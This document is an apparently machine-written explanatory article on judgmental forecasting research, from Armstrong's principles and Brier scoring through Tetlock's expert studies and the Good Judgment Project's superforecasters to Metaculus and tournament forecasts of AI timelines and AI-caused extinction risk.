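# Judgmental forecasting: from Armstrong's principles to Tetlock's superforecasters and the forecasting of AI

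## What judgmental forecasting is and what research had shown by the 2000s

Judgmental forecasting is prediction in which people decide the final number or probability, though they may study data or start from a statistical model's output. Companies use it to plan their stock, and doctors use it to weigh treatments. It matters most when past data are scarce or do not yet reflect a coming change. Researchers did little empirical work on it before 1960. Since then, psychologists, statisticians and management scientists have tested how accurate people's forecasts are and which procedures improve them.

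A supermarket's software makes a statistical forecast when it computes next week's milk sales from three years of past sales. A doctor who estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of leaving intensive care alive is making a judgmental forecast. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, used the price of chromium to show what each approach is good for. A statistical method uses the price history efficiently and always gives the same answer for the same data, but it uses no information from outside that history. An expert may know that a policy change is about to move the price, but may also see patterns in noise, count one piece of evidence twice, or lean towards the outcome they want.

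### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the other three adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25. That is no better than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Saying 70% each time would have given a better score of 0.21.

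The difference of 0.04 comes from poor calibration. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Here the forecaster said 90% and the frequency was 70%, and the square of that gap is exactly 0.04. The person who says 70% ten times is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which seven events will happen. That takes discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A third forecaster might give 100% to five of the events, all of which happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated and scores 0.12.

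Some papers add the squared gap for "it happens" to the squared gap for "it does not". This doubles every figure above, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a constant 50% scores 0.5.

The 70% in the example is also a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. A forecaster who knows nothing about the case itself can still score fairly well by using the base rate as the forecast. For quantities such as sales, researchers mostly use percentage errors instead of Brier scores, averaging the size of each miss as a share of the true figure.

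### The case against experts

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reviewed the first large body of evidence on expert forecasting for a magazine article. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, concluded that expertise above a low level, which people reach quickly, does not improve accuracy in forecasting change. The title comes from the quip that, whatever the evidence, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers".

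The studies came from finance, medicine, psychology and sport. In one, people with doctorates in psychology, trainees and undergraduates listened to short interviews with clients and predicted how each client would fill out personality tests. Those with doctorates did no better than the trainees, though both groups beat the undergraduates. In another, a celebrated editor of the *Wall Street Journal* was right in 45 of 90 forecasts of turns in the stock market. In a third, twelve hospital professionals predicted how long 379 psychiatric patients would stay. Their hit rates ranged from 63% to 86%, but those with more experience in psychology were no more accurate.

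Armstrong found three studies in which experts did better, each by a small margin. In one, which covered 1,556 published American predictions from 1890 to 1940, the experts were people with experience in the relevant field. His conclusion is also narrower than the slogan. It concerns forecasts of change, and he accepted that experts are useful for assessing current conditions. The article also did not claim to cover every field.

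Armstrong argued that knowledge does not help because experts seldom look for evidence against their own views. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing further triples. The rule was simply that the numbers increase. Only about a quarter of the subjects found it, because most tested just the triples that fitted their first guess. Armstrong advised hiring several inexpensive, independent experts instead of one eminent one, and actively searching for disconfirming facts.

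Armstrong and Kesten Green, an Australian forecasting researcher, later tested the claim on eight real conflicts. People read a description of each conflict and chose from a list the decision they thought the parties had reached. Experts were right in 32% of their 106 forecasts and novices in 29% of their 169, while random choice would have been right 28% of the time. Eight conflicts is a small sample, but better forecasts were possible. Armstrong and Green report in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* that groups who acted out the parties' roles until they reached a decision produced forecasts with 57% less error, on average, than unaided experts. They also count Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts, published in 2005, as support for the seer-sucker theory.

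### Three methods from Principles of Forecasting

Better procedures might improve forecasts even if better experts did not. In the late 1990s Armstrong had 39 researchers from several disciplines summarise what experiments had shown about forecasting, and 123 expert reviewers checked their work. The resulting handbook, *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), contained 139 principles, each stating what to do in a particular situation. The profession was slow to adopt them. A 2001 review of 17 forecasting textbooks found that the typical book mentioned 19% of the principles.

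The simplest of the methods is to combine forecasts, also called aggregation. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends collecting at least five forecasts from people or methods that draw on different information. Each forecaster works alone. The organiser fixes the weights in advance, normally equal ones, and averages the forecasts after leaving out the highest and lowest. If one forecast is 40, another is 60 and the truth is 50, each misses by 10 but their average is exact.

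That result depends on the errors being in opposite directions. Had the two forecasts been 40 and 44, their average of 42 would have missed by 8, which is the average of the two misses. If each of n unbiased forecasts has error variance σ², and any two errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and twenty reduce it to 0.525σ², but no number of forecasts brings it below 0.5σ². This explains Armstrong's two rules, that five forecasts capture most of the gain and that variety matters more than the number of forecasts. One study of company earnings supports the second rule. Combining two sets of analysts' forecasts cut the error by 0.6%, while combining analysts' forecasts with a statistical extrapolation cut it by 5.2%.

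Over 30 comparisons, Armstrong found that equal-weights combining reduced error by 12.5% on average, within a range of 3% to 24%. Every comparison showed a gain, but the gain was measured against the average error of the separate forecasts, and on most error measures an average forecast mathematically cannot do worse than that. The studies therefore show the size of the gain, but not that combining beats the best single forecaster, though it sometimes does. Clemen (1989) reviewed some 200 papers and called the results on combining "virtually unanimous". *Combining forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) later reported error reductions of between 16% and 59% in forecasts of six elections. Equal weights are only a starting point. When a researcher weighted earnings forecasts by their past accuracy, the error fell from 56% to 52.8%.

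Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, adds an exchange of reasons. A facilitator sends the same written questions to a panel of experts, usually between five and twenty. Each expert replies privately with a forecast and the reasons for it. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary and asks everyone to forecast again. After two or three rounds, when the answers have mostly stopped changing, the median of the last round becomes the forecast. Anonymity keeps a senior or talkative member from dominating the group. It also means the panel never meets, so the process relies on the facilitator. A capable facilitator can greatly raise the chance of success, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a page of an online forecasting textbook.

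In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright tallied studies comparing Delphi panels with other methods. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods, so the benefit may come from structure in general. The tally also omits the size of the differences in accuracy, and the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea. Armstrong and Green expect Delphi to work best when each expert holds different information, because exchanging reasons is then most useful.

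A prediction market also pools scattered information, but through the prices of contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 62 cents, people read the price as a probability of 62%. A trader who believes the true chance is 75% expects to gain 13 cents by buying, and such purchases push the price up. The price responds quickly to news, but traders don't have to explain their reasoning, as Delphi participants do. Prediction markets have a mixed record. In business forecasting, averages of people's judgments beat market prices in two of three comparisons that Armstrong and Green cite. But across 44 elections in eight countries outside the United States, betting markets outperformed experts, polls and econometric models.

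Judgmental bootstrapping is the oddest of these methods, because it replaces experts with a copy of themselves. As Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, sets it out, the analyst first finds out what information an expert uses, then has the expert forecast a large number of cases, at least 20 if the cases are invented and more than 100 if they are real. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the expert's answers:

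Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

The X's are the pieces of information, and Y′ is the expert's forecast. The formula does not include the actual outcomes, so the method works even where nobody has recorded them. For new cases, the analyst uses the formula instead of the expert.

In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes fitted such a model to the decisions of the committee that admitted doctoral students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The inputs included grades, test scores and the quality of the applicant's college. Across 384 applicants, the model's ratings correlated with the committee's at 0.78, and the committee had admitted nobody from the bottom 55% of the model's ranking. A year later Dawes compared both sets of ratings with the progress of 19 students. The model's ratings correlated with success about twice as strongly as the committee's. The sample was small, but such models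 are usually more accurate than the experts whose decisions they are fitted to. In eleven comparisons across several fields, the model was more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. Armstrong and Green estimate that the typical reduction in error is about 6%.

Experts apply their own rules inconsistently, because they tire and weigh the same fact differently on different days. A regression fitted to an expert's forecasts can beat the expert because it applies the same rule every time. It also applies a bad rule consistently, which seems to explain the one case in which the model did worse. Interviewers of Israeli conscripts gave credit for independence, which had no obvious bearing on the disciplinary offences that the researchers used as their test. Other results suggest that the exact weights hardly matter. In a reanalysis of four studies, models that gave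 every input the same weight did better than the bootstrapping models. Experts seem to contribute by choosing the inputs and judging whether each one should raise or lower the forecast.

A formula also ignores any relevant fact that nobody thought to include. The psychologist Paul Meehl's example was a broken leg. A model of racehorses with no variable for health, for instance, would keep favoring a lame horse. Armstrong found no study in which this had caused a serious problem, and he blamed the method's slow adoption on pride. The owner of an ice hockey team that used the method to choose players told him that rival teams would not copy it because "they have too much confidence in their own judgment".

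### The case for judgment

Other researchers thought broken legs were common enough to matter. In *Judgmental forecasting*, Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) reviewed over 200 studies from 25 years of work and described how attitudes had changed. Researchers had once considered judgment harmful to accuracy. They now saw it as indispensable, though prone to many biases, and were studying when it helps.

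Some of the evidence for this view came from Armstrong's own reviews. Across 14 studies of annual company earnings, judgmental forecasts were more accurate than extrapolations. Armstrong and Collopy reviewed 47 studies that combined judgment with statistical methods. They found that combining the two generally helps when the experts know something relevant that the data leave out, and harms when their judgment is biased or unstructured. In one of those studies, warehouse planners forecast the next day's shipments. For the most erratic products, their judgment alone did better than any combination with a statistical method.

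Businesses most often combine computer forecasts with human judgment by having a planner adjust the forecast the computer produces. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food manufacturer, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed the planners and sat in on review meetings. The food company's planners changed 91% of the forecasts that their expensive software produced. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8%, but they had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

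At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, but the effect varied widely with the size and direction of the change. Large changes tended to help, while small ones did little. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis of all four companies, found that small changes often made forecasts worse. Downward changes were much more likely to improve a forecast than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. If the three companies had made only the downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

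Fildes and Goodwin attribute the pattern to planners' motives and information. A large change exposes planners to blame, so they make one only when they have solid news, such as a lost customer. They often make small changes to show that they are doing their job. Upward changes reflect the sales department's hopes. The 20-point figure is calculated from past data, and few companies could work under such a ban, since promotions do raise sales. Fildes and Goodwin suggest milder remedies: recording a reason for every change, reviewing large errors without assigning blame, and giving the software more than a few months of history.

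At the retailer, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. This was partly because many of the forecasters were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling that figure a forecast. It was bound to show large errors when compared with actual sales. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to forecast the most likely demand first and then decide on the safety margin.

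These findings contradict the seer-sucker review less than they first seem to, because Armstrong's complaint was about general expertise, whereas the useful adjustments relied on particular facts that the computer lacked. Later research has not settled on one side either. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues still describe human judgment as good at spotting a break with the past but liable to see patterns where there are none.

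### Biases and the problem of rare events

Paul Goodwin of the University of Bath and George Wright of Durham Business School edited a book on forecasting with judgment in 1998. In 2010 they took up the hardest case, rare events with large consequences. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* starts from three mental shortcuts that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had identified.

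Availability means judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. It leads people to overestimate the chance of events that have been in the news and underestimate the chance of events that have not happened for decades. Representativeness leads people to ignore base rates when they have a vivid description of the case. In one survey of entrepreneurs, more than 80% put their own chance of success at 70% or better, while the survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33%. Anchoring means starting from a familiar number and adjusting it too little. If each of 100 independent parts has a 90% chance of working, people stay too close to 90% when they estimate the chance that all of them will work. The true figure is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003%.

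Sometimes asking a different question is enough to correct the problem. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people reason better about frequencies than about the probability of a single event, so one might ask the entrepreneurs what percentage of new businesses succeed. Forecasters can also split a hard judgment into easier parts, and experts can list similar past cases before they forecast. All of these remedies depend on a record of comparable cases, which forecasters lack for rare events.

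Biases are one of six obstacles that Goodwin and Wright list. There may be too few past cases, or conditions may have changed since they occurred. A statistical model may assume the wrong distribution. For example, under the normal curve that many financial models use, the stock market crash of October 1987 was a fall of 20 standard deviations, which should not occur in the lifetime of the universe. Forecasters may mistake a correlation for a cause. A whole profession may also frame a problem in the same way, as Goodwin and Wright believe the finance industry did before the mortgage crisis of 2008.

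They then find a weakness in each method. Delphi could in principle help where past cases are few, because experts exchange reasons, but those reasons may all rest on the same false theory. Traders in a prediction market may also share the fashionable view. Scoring does little to expose errors. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters when the true chance of each is 3%. That error adds, on average, only 0.0004 to the Brier score, and about one time in twenty none of the disasters happens, which makes the forecaster look accurate.

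Goodwin and Wright think that even a low probability is useful if it is reliable. Given a reliable probability of an earthquake in a particular county over the next ten years, for example, officials can work out sensibly how much to spend on preparing for it. Where no reliable figure exists, Goodwin and Wright see two options. An organisation can limit the damage from bad surprises and position itself to benefit from good ones, without having to forecast either. Or it can try to widen its own thinking by appointing people to argue against the accepted view, and by adding such debate to Delphi and to scenario planning, in which managers work through several futures without assigning probabilities to them.

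## Tetlock's tests of experts and the search for better forecasters, 1984 to 2015

Political experts are harder to test than most of the experts in Armstrong's review, because they seldom state a probability. *Hvordan forbedre treffsikkerheten til prediksjoner av internasjonal politikk* (Beadle, 2021), a review for the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, cites a study in which some people took "possible" to mean less than 10% and others more than 50%. Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy heard that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who chose the phrase later said he had meant about one in three, but Kennedy took it to mean better than even.

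The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected numerical forecasts from experts from 1984 to 2003 and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 experts worked in universities, governments and think tanks. They had 12 years of relevant experience on average, 52% held doctorates, and most had given interviews to major news media. Each made shorter-term and longer-term forecasts about four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it.

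Most questions offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Other questions asked whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger. The experts gave 82,361 probabilities in all, or about 27,500 three-way forecasts.

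### What Tetlock found about experts

The average expert was only slightly more accurate than someone who gives every outcome the same probability, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. More education or experience made little difference. Experts forecasting in their own field often did worse than experts from other fields, much as Armstrong would have expected.

Simple extrapolation of each case's past trend beat all the human forecasters on the book's chart of calibration against discrimination, which Kokotajlo (2019) describes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. More elaborate statistical models did better still. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple actuarial models, which rely on how often events have happened before.

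The experts' accuracy approached chance on questions three to five years ahead but was better on shorter-range ones. They were also far more accurate than the undergraduates in the study, and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that "while experts are bad, others are worse". Many people know the study for the line that experts forecast no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, but in *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

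The "dilettantes" whom the book compares with experts were other experts forecasting outside their specialism. The study is therefore good evidence that narrow specialisation added little. Another common misreading is that well-informed amateurs matched the experts, but the study offers no evidence that an ordinary newspaper reader can match a professional.

Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. He gave them a questionnaire about how they reasoned and placed them on a scale between two types, which he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing, such as the balance of power, and apply it everywhere with confidence, while "foxes" know many small things, combine them case by case, and doubt that politics is very predictable. Foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination,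 but even they were less accurate than trend extrapolation.

The distinction also depends on how researchers measure it. In Tetlock's later project, forecasters rated themselves on a five-point scale from fox to hedgehog, and Mellers and colleagues found no significant relation between these ratings and accuracy. Scores on a seven-item test of actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, weakly predicted accuracy (a correlation of 0.10).

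### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's first study measured accuracy without trying to improve it. He got the chance to try when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams forecast the same events using any methods they liked. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

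IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before 1 January 2012 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three-month period. Questions stayed open for a little over three months on average. Volunteers chose which ones to answer, gave a probability for each, and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed. The project scored every day's forecast and averaged the scores.

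The volunteers were also subjects in an experiment, which *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes. In the first year the project randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training or to none, and also to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, to join an online team, or to trade in a prediction market. The more effective training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to start from comparable past cases, to average several estimates where they had them, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. Team members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's reasoning.

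The table shows average Brier scores for the second year, on a scale from 0 to 2, for questions open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

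In the middle period, training alone lowered the score by about 8%, and training plus a team lowered it by 28%. Teams helped more than training did, and in the first and last weeks training added nothing for people already in teams. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that over all four years, training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. That is a large gain from less than an hour of instruction. The benefits of training and teams both remained after the researchers accounted for some people forecasting later or updating more often.

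The project won every year of the tournament, and its best methods were 35% to 72% more accurate than the other teams'. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes this success to choosing talented people, training them, putting them in teams, and combining their forecasts well.

Part of the margin may have come from the scoring. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that averaging daily scores rewards exaggeration when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards. If it happens, the question closes and only the early forecast counts. If it does not, the forecaster drops to 0% and earns perfect scores for the second half, which halves the penalty for the early error. On the 0-to-1 scale, someone who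 honestly says 60% at the start can expect a score of 0.168, while someone who says 75% can expect a better score of 0.15. Sempere and Lawsen think that exploiting this flaw could have given the project an advantage of 10% to 20%, but the project would still have won without it.

### Superforecasters

After the first year, the researchers put the 60 most accurate volunteers, five from each experimental condition, into five elite teams of twelve. These first superforecasters were about 2% of the participants, and the project picked a new top 2% each year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) objects to talking about this figure as if Tetlock had discovered that 2% of people belong to a separate class, since he chose the cut-off himself.

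As a group, the 60 kept their lead in the second year. If luck had put them at the top, their scores should have slipped back towards the average. The 2014 paper found that the elite teams beat every other group by a wide margin, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy held up for two years in a row. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas luck alone would have kept only about 2% of them in the top 2%. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65.

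The elite teams may have benefited from their flattering title, able colleagues and much harder work, as well as from their members' talent. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Because the project gave all 60 superforecasters the title and put them in elite teams, nobody can tell how well they would have done if they had carried on as before.

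The main analysis in the 2015 paper excludes the elite teams, so it offers some evidence about skill that does not depend on them. It covers 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.30, while spreading probability evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.53. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. The gap between the groups lasted for the rest of the two years.

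Accuracy correlated modestly with intelligence (0.22), political knowledge (0.22), training (0.17) and working in a team (0.30). The correlation with one intelligence test fell from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to 0.10 over the last 50, which may mean that practice partly makes up for lower ability. The correlation with political knowledge suggests that knowing the subject still matters among people who are already well informed, though it does not contradict Armstrong's view that a little expertise helps and more does not.

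Superforecasters were better calibrated than other forecasters, but much of their lead came from discrimination. The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Variability depends only on the base rate. In the earlier example of ten events, seven of which happened, it was 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The forecaster who gave five events 100% and the other five 40% had no calibration error and a discrimination of 0.09, so the score was 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

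Even good forecasters had little chance of foreseeing some events. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began with estimates near the base rate of 20% and lowered them as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On this question, the trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

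### Combining the forecasts

The project did not submit any one person's forecast. At first it submitted simple means and medians. Later it gave more weight to recent forecasts, since people who had just updated probably had newer information, and to people with better records. It then extremised the weighted average *p*, pushing it away from 50%:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The formula raises the odds to the power a, so a = 1 changes nothing. With a = 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and 30% becomes about 16%.

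The adjustment helps because an average is too close to 50% when each person holds only part of the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two experts each see one past flip come up heads, and each correctly gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. The right combined forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because the coin has then come up heads twice. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3 in both cases, while extremising with a ≈ 1.6 gives about 3/4.

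How far to extremise therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and the project's data fit this account. Forecasts from a large crowd of people working alone needed a lot of extremising, and those from ordinary teams needed less. Forecasts from superforecaster teams needed none, because the members had already shared what they knew. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows mathematically that when forecasters hold different amounts of information, extremising slightly is more likely to help than to harm. In their 2023 paper, Mellers and colleagues warn against extremising much where rare disasters dominate and the past looks deceptively calm, which is the problem that worried Goodwin and Wright.

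Pavel Atanasov and other members of the project compared polls with prediction markets by randomly assigning volunteers to one or the other. Tetlock reported that markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, while superforecaster teams beat markets by 15% to 30%. The best polls, combined with the best of the algorithms described above, often matched or beat the markets.

Ville Satopää and colleagues later asked why training, teams and the selection of top performers had worked. Their model divides forecasting error into bias, which pushes forecasts consistently in one direction; lack of information; and noise, which is variation unrelated to the outcome. Noise reduction accounted for more than half of the gain from all three measures, although the researchers had expected training to work mainly by reducing bias. Judgmental bootstrapping also improves forecasts by reducing noise.

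### The claim about intelligence analysts

The project's best-known result is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote in the *Washington Post* on 1 November 2013 that the "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted communications. By April 2014, *The Washington Times* (2014) had repeated the figure from an NPR report, this time for the top 1% of forecasters.

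People usually support the claim with an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. The study compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market for analysts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. But that method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, then weighted and extremised them. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, concede that no data compare superforecasters directly with analysts. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions. They add that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, and that his figure may have come from the previous year's forecasts, though they do not know what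 he had seen.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022; "technicalities" is a pseudonym), a review by the research consultancy Arb, argues that much of the 34.7% came from the algorithm. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both groups used prediction markets. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Nobody knows how the analysts would have done if someone had polled them and extremised the result. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler reply that in the following year a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the project's best algorithm. That is evidence of the superforecasters' skill, but the comparison is indirect because the years and questions differed.

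The analysts' market may also be a poor stand-in for expert analysis, because some analysts may have answered questions far from their specialities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found the market more accurate than the agencies' written reports, but the comparison relied on five analysts' guesses at the probabilities the reports implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, points out that the readers who were better forecasters also made more accurate guesses (a correlation of 0.98). The reports' apparent accuracy may therefore depend on who read them.

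The narrower claim that remains is that volunteers without secret information, their forecasts combined by a good algorithm, beat a market of analysts who had it. That is impressive, but it does not show that superforecasters beat experts in general. Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, in which the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

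### How far the results reach

The poor results of the experts in Tetlock's first study and the better results of the trained volunteers in his second are hard to compare directly, because the experts often had to look years ahead, while the volunteers' questions stayed open for about 100 days. The experts also did better over shorter periods. On the volunteers' questions, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This is a strong result, but it still concerns less than a year.

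The tournament also needed questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, and IARPA chose ones for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well people can forecast very rare events or matters that they cannot define precisely in advance.

The volunteers were also unusual. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests to get in, 83% were men, and 76% were US citizens. They enjoyed forecasting enough to do it for a small payment that did not depend on accuracy. An organisation that trains its existing staff might see a smaller gain. Beadle doubted that the findings would carry over to Norwegian security questions. Between 2017 and 2020, FFI ran its own tournament with Norwegian participants, asking about events from 100 days to five years ahead.

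## Human forecasts of AI progress and AI risk, 2015 to 2026

Questions in the IARPA tournament stayed open for about 100 days and had clear answers. Forecasts of AI often concern events decades away that have no precedent and that people define in different ways. Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, and many of those about AI's abilities were too low.

### Metaculus and the date of general AI

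The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, a forecasting website, in 2015. Anyone can give a probability for an event, or a probability distribution for a date or a quantity. The site scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. It is not a prediction market, because nobody buys or sells anything.

Metaculus's main output is the community prediction, a median of users' current forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In Metaculus's example, three users say 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. If the user who said 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%, halfway between the other two. The weights are proportional to e^√n, where n is a forecast's position from oldest to newest. Among 100 forecasts, the newest dozen carry about half the weight, so the figure can respond to news before everyone has updated. The site hides the figure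 when a question first opens so that early guesses do not anchor later ones. By default, the figure also excludes bots, which compete against people in separate contests.

On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108. Its record on AI is weaker. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reports a score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, where a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. In one tally, 13 AI questions had forecasts from a year before the outcome, and those forecasts scored about 0.25, no better than a constant 50%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions, since a low Brier score is easier to get on events that almost never happen.

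In Metaculus' best-known AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters predict when someone will announce a single system that passes several tests. One test is a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to tell the system from a person. The median answer was January 2032 in December 2024, April 2030 two months later, and September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki. The latest median, from the second half of 2026, is 8 November 2030. The median has shown no clear direction, but the roughly 1,900 forecasters have become more certain. The middle half of the distribution now runs from March 2028 to October 2036, compared with July 2027 to April 2043 in December 2024.

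A companion question has easier tests, such as solving the mathematics part of a college entrance exam from a picture. The Decoder reported that the forecast date for this question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. The January 2026 forecast was too early, as the question is still open and the median is now September 2027.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

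A forecasting tournament about the year 2100 has to pay its winners before the outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such long-range questions, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried a different design in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022.

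The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. For the distant questions, they also predicted one another's forecasts. FRI paid bonuses to people who did this accurately and wrote persuasive explanations. This method rewards people for knowing the consensus, so it cannot expose an error that everyone shares. Such shared errors were one of Goodwin and Wright's worries about forecasting rare events.

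| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the dates come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The 3% is the median of the AI specialists, not of all 89 experts. Only nine domain experts gave a date for advanced AI. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

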